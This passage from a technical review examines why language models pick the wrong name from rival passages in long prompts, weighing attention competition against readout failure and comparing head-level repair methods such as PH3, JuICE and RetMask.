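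Finally, a crossing can appear many layers after its cause. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, studied a prompt format in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judged 9.11 to be larger than 9.8, although it answered correctly in another format. The logit lens showed the two runs separating at layer 25 of 32. Copying all of layer 25 from the correct run into the incorrect one produced gibberish. Copying only the attention output of layer 10 corrected the answer, but doing the same at layer 9 or 11 did not.

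This case is narrow because Sandoval repeated the test 1,000 times with settings that normally make the model give the same output each time, and the repair failed on the one other pair of numbers that produced the error. Still, it shows that the visible split can come 15 layers after a point where an intervention works. Layers 1 to 4 of the six-layer example would therefore be worth patching too, even though Dahl leads in all of them.

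## Looking at the wrong passage or misreading the right one

When a layer trace turns from Dahl to Moe, the heads responsible may have attended to the wrong passage because rival text drew attention away from the evidence. Alternatively, they may have attended to the right passage while Moe's name reached the answer by another route. In that case, content from rival passages corrupted the readout, the step from the information the model holds to the answer it gives.

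Suppose the main copying heads give 80% of their attention to Dahl and 20% to Moe, and that full attention would add 4 to a name's logit. These heads then raise Dahl's margin over Moe by 3.2 − 0.8 = 2.4. If other parts of the model add 5 to Moe's logit, the margin is −2.6 and the model answers "Moe", even though its main heads attended mostly to the right passage. If those heads gave all their attention to Dahl, the margin would still be 4 − 5 = −1.

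### How rivals take attention from the evidence

Softmax gives an evidence token with score $s^*$ the share

$$a^* = \frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*}+\sum_j e^{s_j}},$$

where the sum runs over all the other tokens. Because the scores are exponents, a few high-scoring tokens can outweigh thousands of low-scoring ones. In this example the evidence and each rival score 6, and neutral tokens score −3:

| Other tokens | Attention left on the evidence |
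|---|---:|
| 1,000 neutral | 0.89 |
| 10,000 neutral | 0.45 |
| 1,000 neutral and one rival | 0.47 |
| 1,000 neutral and three rivals | 0.24 |

One equal rival takes as much attention as about 8,100 neutral tokens.

Most rivals score somewhat lower than the evidence. *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) measured the gap in the retrieval heads of Llama-3.1-8B. The evidence scored 7 to 10 above repeated filler sentences, but only 2 to 3 above passages on the same topic that lacked the answer. With a gap of 2.5, about twelve rival tokens draw as much attention away from the evidence as one rival token that scores the same as the evidence.

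A small proportion of rivals can therefore cause most of the harm. If 100 of the 1,000 neutral tokens become rivals with a gap of 2.5, the evidence's share falls from 0.89 to 0.11. Converting the other 900 lowers it by only another 0.10, to 0.01. Accuracy fell in a similar pattern when Gao and colleagues replaced filler with related passages in a prompt kept at 128,000 tokens. In one test of Qwen2.5-7B, the first 10% of replacements caused 58% of the total loss in accuracy.

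Another of their results fits less well with the idea that related passages take nearly all the competing attention. Removing only unrelated encyclopedia passages helped about as much as removing only the related ones, until the prompt was down to about 47,000 tokens. If the idea were right, removing the unrelated passages should have made little difference. However, the gaps were measured with repeated filler, and real passages on other subjects may compete more strongly.

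*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* adds a theorem about the number of rivals. It treats their scores as independent random draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The highest of $N$ such scores grows roughly as

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N},$$

which is 2.45σ for 20 rivals, 3.03σ for 100 and 4.29σ for 10,000. A model whose evidence has a fixed advantage will eventually meet a rival that beats it.

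Real attention scores did not follow a normal distribution, but the highest scores in Llama-3-8B came within 7% of the prediction. A higher maximum score also did not necessarily cause errors. Gemma-3-4B answered all 30 prompts correctly in the same kind of test, with up to 100 unrelated sentences around the evidence.

### Attention as a predictor of failure

In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) tested whether the share of attention on the evidence predicts failure. Each prompt contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for the river's code. The rest of the prompt was either neutral text or statements in the same format, with subjects drawn at random from 51 nouns.

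Neutral text barely reduced accuracy, and Qwen2.5-1.5B still gave the right code at least 96% of the time with 32,000 tokens of it. When statements in the same format replaced the neutral text, accuracy fell to 11–21% at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

Liu ran 126,473 trials on five models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Liu measured each trial's loss, meaning the drop in the right code's log-probability compared with a prompt containing only the evidence and the question. Liu also measured how much attention the evidence received from the eight heads that attended to it most in the short prompt. Depending on the model, the logarithm of $1/a^*$ explained 35% to 58% of the variance in loss, while the logarithm of prompt length explained 2% to 8%.

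Qwen2.5-1.5B's loss stayed near zero until the evidence's share of attention fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply. In the softmax example, one equal rival would leave the evidence's share above that threshold, but three would push it below.

Most of the drop in accuracy came from statements about the queried noun, such as a second code for the river. Accuracy was 97% to 100% in prompts without such a statement and 25% to 52% in prompts with at least one. But a question with two codes can't be answered reliably, because nothing in the prompt marks 4821 as the correct one. Much of the link between attention and loss therefore comes from contradictions, whereas the bridge passages don't contradict each other.

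One experiment in *Context Poisoning* has the same problem. The researchers gave Gemma-3-4B a code among 50 other sentences and varied how many of those stated a different code in identical words:

| Rival codes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Measured accuracy | 67% | 33% | 40% | 7% | 13% |
| Accuracy of a random choice among the codes | 50% | 33% | 25% | 17% | 9% |

With only 15 trials for each number of rivals, the results are hard to tell apart from random choice. Gemma made no errors when the other codes had their own label, such as "backup code", even when there were 100 of them.

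### Rivals that share only the format

Moe's passage has the same format as Dahl's but is about a different bridge. Liu separately inserted up to five such statements, and the number inserted explained less than 0.3% of the variance in loss. Among prompts without a contradiction, attention on the evidence explained only 2% to 10% of the variance, partly because the losses were so small.

These results cover only short prompts. A 512-token prompt had room for about 40 statements, and every prompt of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least one contradiction.

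The main experiment in *Context Poisoning* used 300 records, or about 20,000 tokens. Each prompt asked for one fact about a fictional character, such as Stannis Baratheon's castle, and required the model to cite the record it used. When the other 299 records gave the castles of other characters in the same wording, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 100% to 88.9%. GPT-4.1's fell from 100% to 96.7%, a drop that could be due to chance. This is consistent with Liu's finding, since the list was much longer and the models were different.

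The citations suggest that the two models failed in different ways. Claude cited the right record in 88.9% of cases, the same as its accuracy, so it probably picked the wrong record when it erred. GPT-4.1 always cited the right record, even when its answer was wrong. This comparison rests on only about four errors for Claude and two for GPT-4.1, and more than a third of the calls to Claude failed and were excluded. A citation is also part of the model's output, so it does not show which record the attention heads attended to.

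Surprisingly, rivals with the same surname, such as Robert and Renly Baratheon, caused fewer errors. Claude made none and GPT-4.1 made one. This is mildly encouraging for "Halden" and "Varden", although the models may have known some of these characters from training.

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) measured Qwen3-4B-Thinking's attention as it solved simple arithmetic problems with added irrelevant sentences that resembled part of the problem. The model attended much more to those sentences when it answered incorrectly than when it answered correctly.

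The links between attention and error in these studies are all correlations. Liu did not change the attention to see whether the answer changed. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, the model may have attended to the irrelevant sentences because it had already selected them for its answer.

Cheng and colleagues found better causal evidence in small models, where the keys of conflicting records reproduced the failure but their values did not. Since keys determine where attention goes, competition for attention can cause a model to choose the wrong record. It is uncertain how often this happens in large models when the passages are compatible.

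### When attention reaches the right place

*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) tests the two accounts against each other using the N-back test, which psychologists use to study human memory. The model reads a series of letters and says whether the current letter matches the one $N$ places earlier.

With $N = 2$, the sequence K, T, R, T ends in a match. The sequence T, K, R, T does not, because the earlier T is three places back. That T is a lure, the right letter in the wrong place. At $N = 2$, the 15 models, which had 70 million to 14 billion parameters, wrongly reported a match for a median of 79% of lures one place away from the target position, compared with 4% of other non-matches.

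Gong used interchange interventions to find the heads that mattered most for the task, then compared the attention that the top five gave to the target and to its two neighbours. Where they looked depended on the type of error:

- When a model missed a true match, a neighbour received more attention than the target in only 7% to 16% of cases.
- When a model mistook a lure for a match, a neighbour received more attention in 91% to 96% of cases, and it was typically the lure.

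The misses fit the readout account. In 41% to 57% of them, the heads attended to the target but their output pointed to the wrong answer. In another 27% to 43%, the heads' output pointed to the right answer, but later layers lost it.

These percentages are medians, and the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, differed greatly from them. Its attention was off target in 68% of misses at $N = 2$ and 51% at $N = 3$. Gong notes that larger models spread the task over more heads, so the top five heads may not represent the rest well. The criterion is also lenient, because attention could go mainly to some other line and still count as on target.

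Gong argues that lure errors occur because the models treat the lure as a match despite its position, not because attention fails to find it. The heads search for the current letter, so they should find the lure. Probes at the current letter support this view. They separated lures from matches almost perfectly, and correctly identified a median of 95% of the models' lure errors as lures at $N = 2$ and 86% at $N = 3$. The models therefore had the positional information they needed but made little use of it.

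### Sharpening attention or erasing the rivals

If unfocused attention causes errors, concentrating it should reduce them. Gong divided the attention scores of the top three heads by 0.67, which widens the gaps between them. This raised sensitivity, a measure of how well a model separates matches from non-matches, by a median of only 0.05. Chance performance gives a sensitivity of 0, and the unmodified models scored about 1.5 to 2.4 at $N = 2$.

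Gong next estimated the directions in the residual stream that encode letter identity and removed half of that information from every earlier line except the target's. Sensitivity rose by a median of 0.60, and it rose in 42 of the 43 combinations of model and $N$. In Qwen2.5-14B at $N = 3$, it rose from 1.60 to 3.38. Removing random directions had almost no effect.

Gong explains the difference with a simple model of the readout. Let $S$ be the separation between matches and non-matches that the target provides, and $\beta$ the change in that separation caused by rival letters. If the rivals also add random variation $\sigma_D$, and other sources add $\sigma_z$, then removing a fraction $\alpha$ of the rivals' content gives a sensitivity of

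$$d'(\alpha)=\frac{S+(1-\alpha)\beta}{\sqrt{(1-\alpha)^2\sigma_D^2+\sigma_z^2}}.$$

With $S=3$, $\beta=-1$ and both kinds of variation equal to 1, sensitivity is 1.41. Removing half of the rivals' content raises it to 2.24 by reducing both the bias and the variation they cause. Sharpening a head that already gives 90% of its attention to the target can remove only the rival content from the other 10%, and it doesn't remove the content that other heads wrote.

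This comparison does not settle the question, because erasing a lure's letter could repair a failure of attention as well as a failure of readout. Erasing the letter from the residual stream changes the lure's keys as well as its values, so the heads are less likely to attend to the lure. The improvement also came mostly from fewer false reports of a match, and in those errors attention was usually on the lure.

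The small effect of sharpening is also ambiguous, since it helps only if the right item already has the highest score. If the lure scores 3 and the target 2, dividing both scores by 0.67 raises the lure's share of the attention the two receive from 0.73 to 0.82. Sharpening can also disturb a model that learned to work with its normal attention. Gao and colleagues divided the scores by 0.9 in Llama-3.1-8B and found lower accuracy at every proportion of related passages.

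Gong did find that architecture can make attention the limiting factor. Small models with a single attention layer got worse as $N$ increased. Models with two layers and a suitable position encoding could copy the earlier letter in one layer and compare it in the next, and their performance did not decline with $N$. All 15 pretrained models have at least six layers, so this limit should not apply to them.

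### Correct bindings behind wrong answers

The pairs of nouns and action words that Ravulapalli and colleagues used resemble the bridges more than N-back does, because all the pairs share a format, each has its own key, and only one contains the answer.

They ran 600 trials for each of their 16 models, three times over. They used one third of the trials to train the probes, another third to choose which layer to read, and the last third to get the results. This split matters because choosing the layer on the test trials would have inflated the probes' accuracy.

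On trials that the models got wrong, the probe's average accuracy was 0.196 above the chance level of 0.125, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.101 to 0.296 for the difference. The average covers 14 models, because the other two made too few errors. If the probe decoded the correct binding in some failures and performed at chance in the rest, it decoded the binding in about 22% of failures (0.196/0.875). This rough estimate suggests that most failures had some other cause or involved information the probe couldn't detect.

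Models that were better at the task tended to have more readable failures. When the question changed but the list stayed the same, the probe's output changed with the question, and its accuracy averaged 0.371 above chance. So in some failures, the model must have retrieved information about the right pair.

When the probe's prediction differed from the model's answer, the answer was more likely to be wrong. This mismatch distinguished right from wrong answers better than the model's confidence did, but not clearly better than entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible answers.

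### Steering towards the decoded binding

To test whether the decoded information could correct the answer, Ravulapalli and colleagues steered eight of the models. For every action word $c$, they calculated $\mu_c$, the average internal state on trials where $c$ was correct. When the model's answer $e$ differed from the probe's answer $\hat c$, they changed the state $h$ at the end of the question to

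$$h' = h + 0.5\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\mu_{\hat c}-\mu_e}{\lVert \mu_{\hat c}-\mu_e\rVert}.$$

This pushes the state away from the model's answer and towards the probe's, by half the length of $h$. When the two answers agree, it changes nothing. The method does not need the correct answer for the trial it steers, although the probe's training did use correct answers.

These prompts had six pairs, followed by 256 tokens resembling computer code. The researchers scored only the six action words in the prompt, so every error was another of those words.

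| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32.3% | 75.2% | 67% | 93% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32.3% | 69.3% | 65% | 79% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 48.7% | 76.0% | 63% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0% | 47.2% | 29% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.0% | 41.5% | 31% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 24.7% | 28.7% | 10% | 86% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 88.7% | 90.7% | 38% | 97% |
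| Qwen2.5-14B | 89.0% | 89.7% | 52% | 94% |

Steering raised accuracy in all eight models, by an average of 16.8 percentage points. It also made between 3% and 36% of right answers wrong, because the probe was sometimes wrong when the model was right. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, steering corrected wrong answers on about 21% of all trials and made right answers wrong on about 12%. Random pushes of the same size corrected only 2% to 18% of wrong answers, so the direction of the push mattered.

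The researchers also steered towards the true answer instead of the probe's. This corrected at least 88% of the errors in each of six models, but only 54% in Qwen2.5-7B and 18% in DeepSeek-Coder. In those two models, the chosen layer had less effect on the answer, which limits how much a better probe could help.

Successful steering doesn't prove that the original error began after the chosen layer. A strong enough push towards "Dahl" could override an earlier lookup that had ended at Moe. The stronger evidence is that the model's own state was usually enough for the probe to determine which way to push.

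Ravulapalli and colleagues got a similar result by putting the decoded pair back into the prompt just before the question. Across six models, this raised accuracy by an average of 20.5 points, while inserting a wrong pair in the same format lowered it by 9.6. OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, which was already 94% accurate, lost 5.3 points with the decoded pair.

The steering results did not transfer to every model. In a separate implementation with a fixed layer and strength, steering towards the probe's answer corrected at most 18.9% of errors in four small models from outside the Pythia family. When a later instruction replaced an earlier pair, even the probe did little better than guessing on the failures. The bridge facts never change, so they are more like the original lists than the lists with a replaced pair.

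It is still unknown why these models don't use the information. Direct measurement showed no drop in how sensitive their outputs are to the binding on trials they get wrong, so reduced sensitivity does not seem to be the reason.

### Earlier routes for rival content

The two accounts are harder to tell apart when information from the wrong passage reaches other positions before the final lookup. Words in the question can also attend to the passages, so "Varden" in the question could pick up information about Moe. The last position might then attend to the question or to passage B and still receive Moe's name.

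*Back to the Question* (2026) traced such a route in models that read images as well as text. It used questions that a model answered correctly without distractors but incorrectly with them. Stopping the answer position from attending directly to the distractors corrected only 3% of the errors. Stopping the text tokens from attending to the distractors worked better, especially in the middle layers.

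In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja and colleagues found a similar contrast with irrelevant text. Stopping middle-layer heads from attending to that text from the last position raised the right answer's logit by at most 0.17, which did not match the recovery from replacing the same heads' outputs. The interference must therefore have reached these heads mostly through other positions or earlier layers.

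Some of those heads also responded to the type of answer. When the question asked for a capital, they attended strongly to a city such as "Madrid", even if the surrounding sentence did not present it as a capital, and gave little attention to unrelated text. Moe would therefore attract more attention than an ordinary word because he is a person, no matter which bridge he designed.

### Which account fits Moe and Dahl

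The two accounts conflict when applied to the same failure, such as a missed match in N-back, but elsewhere they describe different errors. A second code for the river creates a competition that the model cannot resolve. An N-back lure has the right letter in the wrong position, so the model must combine letter and position, whereas in the bridge question "Varden" is enough to identify the right passage.

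For two short bridge passages, the evidence weakly favours the readout account. Rivals that shared only their format had little effect in Liu's short prompts, which suggests that a different key usually protects the evidence. When the models tested by Ravulapalli and colleagues chose the wrong candidate, their internal states often contained enough information to correct the choice. But the study didn't measure attention, and many errors remained unexplained.

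Competition for attention is more likely in a long series of similar passages, as Claude's wrong citations suggest. It would also be likely if the model represented "Halden" and "Varden" almost identically, as in Cheng and colleagues' experiment with similar cue words. The passages' positions could then add to Moe's advantage.

A direct test would take a bridge prompt that the model answers with "Moe" and force the model's attention heads to attend as they do in a matched run where it answers "Dahl". If the answer changed to "Dahl", misdirected attention would be the likely cause of the error. If the model still answered "Moe", the error would come from what the heads read from the right passage or from what later layers did with it.

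## Attempts to repair the answer by changing heads

Researchers have tried to correct wrong answers by changing what the attention heads do. Most of these repairs alter one term in the formula for a head's output, which one can write as

$$\text{out}_i=\lambda\,W_O\sum_j A_{ij}v_j,\qquad A_{ij}=\text{softmax}_j(s_{ij}+b_j).$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the head's normal attention score. In an unmodified head, $\lambda$ is 1 and every $b_j$ is 0. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 switches the head off, and other values scale its output. A positive $b_j$ raises attention to token $j$, and a negative one lowers it. Training changes the matrices that produce the scores, values and output, but not $\lambda$ or $b_j$.

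The methods also require different information. Raising $b_j$ throughout passage B requires knowing that passage B holds the answer. This is a good way to test whether attention causes the error, but anyone who knew the right passage could just delete passage A. A practical repair can use solved examples to choose which heads to change, but on a new question it can use only the prompt and the model's internal state.

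### Switching heads off

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) introduced an early method of this kind, PH3, in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*. They told eight models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, that the capital of France is Rome and then asked for the capital. They used path patching to find the heads that promoted the memorized answer, Paris, and those that promoted the stated answer, Rome. Removing a small percentage of the heads that promoted the stated answer raised the average share of memorized answers from 49.7% to 93.7%. Removing heads that promoted the memorized answer raised the share of stated answers from 50.3% to 88.8%.

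PH3 can be used without knowing which passage is right, but someone must decide whether to trust the prompt or the model's memory. That decision does not help choose between two names that both come from the prompt. In a smaller experiment, Jin and colleagues put two rival answers in the prompt, one true and one false. GPT-2 XL chose the true one 97.6% of the time, apparently by copying the name that agreed with its memory. It could not choose this way for invented bridges, because it has no memory of them.

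PH3 was also tested on 1,000 real search questions, each with five retrieved passages, and raised recall of the correct answer by an average of 6.2%. This setting is closer to the bridge problem, but recall doesn't show whether the model gave fewer wrong answers from memory or took fewer names from the wrong passage.

### When one head does two jobs

PH3 assumes that a head favours either memory or the prompt. Li, Chen and Tong (2025) found in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* that the same head can do both. They gave Gemma false statements, either as a single sentence or within a longer paragraph that supported them. Removing one head raised the probability of the false answer by 0.13 with the single sentence but lowered it by 0.17 with the paragraph. Two of the four heads with the largest effect on the single-sentence prompts reversed their effect in this way.

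Removing more heads did not always help. With the paragraph in the prompt, the memorized answer had a probability of 0.03. Removing the best head raised this to 0.12 and removing the best three raised it to 0.24, but removing the best ten raised it to only 0.14, even though each of the ten helped when removed alone.

Li and colleagues explain this with a two-layer model. A previous-token head in the first layer prepares the keys, and a single head in the second layer has learned both to copy and to recall facts. Its attention to the word to be copied is proportional to $e^{C_1}$, and its attention to the subject of a known fact is proportional to $e^{C_2}$. Its values promote the two answers with strengths $C_3$ and $C_4$. The model gives the memorized answer when

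$$e^{C_2}C_4 > e^{C_1}C_3 .$$

Suppose the model copies its answer from the passage rather than recalling it, so both heads look like copying heads. Removing the first makes copying impossible, and the second then only recalls facts. Removing the second as well destroys the memorized answer that the repair was meant to restore. In self-repair, a later head takes over the lost function, whereas here the later head switches from copying to recalling facts.

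Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, argue for a clearer separation between answering from the text and answering from memory. They patched Vicuna-7B, Phi-3 and Llama-3-8B on 1,000 questions with a short text. When the models answered from the text, corrupting about ten heads removed nearly all of the answer's probability. When they answered from memory, a similar effect required corrupting more than 30 heads, and the feed-forward networks mattered more.

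However, the published lists of heads overlap. Of the 14 heads listed for answering from the text in Llama-3-8B, six are also among the roughly 80 listed for answering from memory. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about one. The two circuits differ overall, but removing one would still damage the other.

An experiment that changes the right heads can still give wrong results if the code is wrong. The matrix $W_O$ mixes the outputs of all heads in a layer, so a program has to zero a head before that step. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited existing code that zeroed heads after it. In GPT-2 small, the effects measured by that code had almost no correlation (0.057) with those measured by the correct method, and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads had none in common.

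### Scaling a head's output

Weakening a head is less drastic than removing it. *SEAL* (2025) first removed heads one at a time to see which helped and which harmed retrieval from long texts. Multiplying the harmful heads' outputs by 0.9 raised accuracy from 32% to 56% on prompts of 31,000 tokens. Also multiplying the helpful heads' outputs by 1.1 raised accuracy further.

Scaling a head by a positive $\lambda$ can't change which name it favours. If a head adds $c_D$ to Dahl's logit and $c_M$ to Moe's, scaling changes its direct contribution to the margin from $c_D-c_M$ to $\lambda(c_D-c_M)$. Scaling therefore works only if the same heads are harmful from one question to the next. A head that wrongly copies Moe's name when the question is about Varden may be right to copy it when the question is about Halden.

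Li and colleagues' own repair, JuICE, addresses the problem of heads changing jobs. It uses four examples to find heads that help under every type of conflict, then runs the model twice. The first run saves those heads' outputs, and the second adds a scaled copy of them:

$$\text{out}'_i=\text{out}_i+\alpha\,\text{out}^{(1)}_i .$$

Here $\text{out}^{(1)}_i$ comes from the first run and $\alpha$ can be positive or negative. Because the first run is undisturbed, a change to an early head cannot alter the correction applied to a later one. These are Gemma's average accuracies on six kinds of fact when the aim was to restore the memorized answer:

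| | No false statement | One false sentence | Supporting paragraph |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unmodified | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| PH3 | 61.2% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
| JuICE with one run | 76.7% | 59.4% | 52.7% |
| JuICE with two runs | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |

On prompts that needed no repair, PH3 lowered accuracy by 17 points in one model and by only 2 points in Llama-2-7B. JuICE avoided this loss in both models. JuICE can also increase the prompt's influence on the answer. On questions whose passages contained a substituted answer, it raised Gemma's accuracy from 38.7% to 58.4%.

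JuICE is better than PH3 at choosing between memory and the prompt, but it has the same limitation for the bridges. If the chosen heads copied Moe in the first run, adding more of their output would promote Moe again.

### Raising attention to chosen text

Setting $b_j$ to $\log\beta$ multiplies a token's attention weight by $\beta$ before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. In this example $\beta$ is 3:

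| | Dahl | Moe | Other text |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unmodified | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Raised on Dahl only | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| Raised on both names | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.44 |

Raising attention to both names leaves Dahl with twice Moe's attention, but the gap between them grows along with their combined share. If Moe had started with 0.20 and Dahl with 0.10, the same change would have widened Moe's lead. A method that does not distinguish between the names therefore increases whatever difference in attention already exists.

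Basu and colleagues increased the models' attention to a single answer. They used questions that the models had answered from memory because the text contained an implausible replacement for the answer, such as a dash. Scaling attention in the three most important layers of the context circuit made the models give the replacement in 92% of cases. Disabling the main feed-forward networks of the memory circuit had the same effect in 68% of cases.

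The main text describes this as scaling attention to the answer's position, which requires knowing where the answer is. The appendix instead describes multiplying the highest attention score in the text by 10, which doesn't require knowing this but would increase attention to Moe whenever he had the highest score. The intervention is also very strong. If Dahl's score rises from 3 to 30 and Moe's stays at 2, Moe receives almost no attention.

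*DySCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's own attention to select which text to emphasize. Before each new token, it averages the attention of known retrieval heads and selects the tokens that together receive most of it, typically 95%. It then adds $\log\beta$ to those tokens' attention scores in every head. Relative gains reached 25% on two tests with 128,000-token prompts.

The motivation came from a task in which Qwen3-8B had to follow a path through a long list of links. As the list grew, accuracy at each step fell from over 90% to about 20%. The retrieval heads usually still ranked the right link among the top 5%, but their attention had become spread too thinly across the list. In a list of 1,000 links, though, the top 5% contains 50, so the selection could easily include the wrong links ranked closest to the right one.

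*Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) applies a stricter version of the same idea. When the model needs information, the method gives it only the passages around the tokens that the active retrieval heads attend to most, which amounts to setting $b_j$ to $-\infty$ everywhere else. If those heads attended most to passage A, Dahl would be masked out entirely. The position correction described earlier also works without a label, but it removes only the part of the attention that depends on position.

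Basu and colleagues also used a single head to find the source of an answer. For each answer token, their method, AttnAttrib, takes the sentence that head attends to most. Adding these sentences to the prompt improved accuracy by up to 9% on several sets of questions. The head often attended to the answer in the text even when the model answered from memory, so it could supply information the model had not used. In the bridges example, the same head might point to the sentence about Moe, and repeating that sentence in the prompt would reinforce the error.

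### Changing how the question and passages interact

Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, based their repair on a comparison of 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each of three sets of questions that require combining several passages. For each answer, they built a graph whose nodes are tokens at particular layers and whose links show how much one node contributes to another.

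In correct answers, information travelled along longer paths and through more connections, and the answer depended less on any single token. Correct answers also involved more activity in layers 8 to 18, while wrong answers involved more in the early layers. A classifier trained on the graphs recognized wrong answers an average of 11.5% better than the model did when prompted to judge its own answers. The graphs hold attention fixed at its observed values, so they show where information went but not why a head attended to a particular passage.

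Guo and colleagues then examined 667 questions with both relevant and irrelevant passages. In the first eight layers, links among the words of the question were stronger when the model answered correctly, while links from the question to parts of the answer that matched the retrieved text were stronger when it answered wrongly. They conclude that the model started using the passages before it had properly processed the question.

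Their repair multiplies the attention weights by a factor that depends on the layer and the type of text:

$$A'_{ij}=\alpha^{(\ell)}_{ij}A_{ij}.$$

In early layers, $\alpha$ is 1.5 between words of the question and 0.5 for attention to the passages. In later layers, it is 1.5 between the question and the answer being written. Using the method requires knowing where the question and passages begin and end, but not which passage is right. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, which is about 34 more correct answers.

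Halving attention to all passages does not change the ratio between Dahl's share and Moe's. Any benefit for the bridges would have to come from a clearer representation of "Varden" in the question, which later heads could match. That is plausible, but the published examples show other kinds of repair. In one, the model had stopped a step early, naming an actor when the question asked for the character he played. The researchers also measured the gain on the same 667 questions in which they had found the pattern, which may overstate how well the repair would work on new questions.

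### Training with the heads removed

Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, used ablation to produce training data. Their method, RetMask, has three steps:

1. Find the retrieval heads with the usual needle test. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this gave 40 heads.
2. Have the model answer about 294,000 ordinary requests twice, once normally and once with those heads switched off.
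3. Train the model to prefer the normal answer, $y_w$, to the damaged one, $y_l$.

The third step minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right]\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the probability under the original model, and $\beta$ controls the strength of the preference. The loss falls when training makes the normal answer more likely relative to the damaged one. The method needs neither correct answers nor the right passages.

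On HELMET, a collection of long-text tests, Llama's average score rose from 46.40 to 48.68 with 128,000-token prompts. Most of the improvement came from tasks such as ranking passages, where the score rose from 13.73 to 18.16. The retrieval scores of the 40 heads rose by an average of 0.051, compared with 0.001 for the other heads, so training mainly affected the intended heads.

The gain on questions with retrieved passages was much smaller, as these scores show:

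| Source of the rejected answers | Llama's score |
|---|---:|
| No training | 58.58 |
| Random non-retrieval heads off | 59.00 |
| Random heads off | 59.29 |
| Retrieval heads off | 59.71 |
| A smaller model | 60.83 |

Answers from a smaller model were more useful here than answers from a model without its retrieval heads. In Qwen3-8B, RetMask lowered the score on these questions from 53.79 to 53.58. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences this small may be due to chance.

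The damaged answers suggest one reason. In a published example, the model without retrieval heads shortened a company's name to "Chengdu", the city where the company is based. Training the model to prefer the normal answer over a damaged one teaches it to reproduce a name accurately, but not to choose between two names. Training on bridge questions with "Dahl" as the preferred answer and "Moe" as the rejected one would teach that choice directly, but would require knowing the right answers.

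### Tests for a repair

Higher accuracy on the questions that motivated a repair is weak evidence that the repair fixed the cause of the wrong answers. Five further tests would help show whether it did.

Researchers should also apply the same change to random heads from the same layers, because almost any change in an influential layer may alter the answer. With $R$ random sets, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(R+1)$, which is 0.048 for 20 sets and 0.001 for 1,000. Huang used 1,000 sets, chose the heads on separate questions, and removed heads from GPT-2 small one at a time. Removing one of the five chosen heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer in a copying task by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.051 for the random heads. The evidence that the chosen heads mattered more for copying than for arithmetic was weak, and it became weaker in a larger run. Huang measured log-probability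 because accuracy can hide a change when scores are near 0% or 100%, and the model scored 99.5% on copying and 0% on arithmetic.

Heads that attend about as much as the selected heads to the relevant part of the prompt are another useful control. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) used both controls in a model that processes images as well as text. One selected set of heads had a larger effect than all 20 sets matched for layer and attention, but at least one of the 20 sets matched for layer alone had an effect at least as large.

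A repair should also leave correct answers alone. If the model starts with accuracy $a$, and the repair corrects a fraction $f$ of wrong answers and spoils a fraction $b$ of right ones, accuracy changes by

$$\Delta=(1-a)f-ab.$$

Guo and colleagues' gain of 5.1 points could come from correcting 12% of the errors and spoiling no right answers, or from correcting 30% of the errors and spoiling 14% of the right answers. The earlier study of probe-based steering reported both fractions, so its results are easier to judge.

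The main doubt about removing entrainment heads is that it may work by weakening all copying. This doubt applies equally to PH3 and JuICE when they favour memory. Questions that require the model to copy an invented name would show whether a repair works this way.

PH3 identified heads using short statements about capitals. Changing those heads also worked on longer documents about capitals, but it worked less well for other facts. In GPT-2 XL, it raised the share of memorized answers from 59.2% to 97.9% for capitals and from 41.5% to 53.1% for continents.

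Finally, researchers should test the repair with the passages in both orders and a question about each of the two bridges, which gives four prompts. A repair that always favours the second passage or always promotes Dahl would get only two right.

This table compares the main experiments, with a dash where they include no such test of the repair:

| Repair | Random heads | Previously correct answers | Copying from the prompt | New formats | Reversed passages |
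|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PH3 | – | – | Recall up 6.2% with five passages | Statements to documents | – |
| JuICE | – | Accuracy kept without a false statement | 38.7% to 58.4% when favouring the prompt | Sentences and paragraphs | – |
| AttnAttrib | – | Overall accuracy only | Up to 9% better | Several sets of questions | – |
| Rescaling by layer | – | Overall accuracy only | 56.5% to 61.6% with mixed passages | – | – |
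| RetMask | Yes, but not matched by layer | General skills mostly kept | 58.58 to 59.71 with retrieved passages | Seven kinds of long-text task | – |

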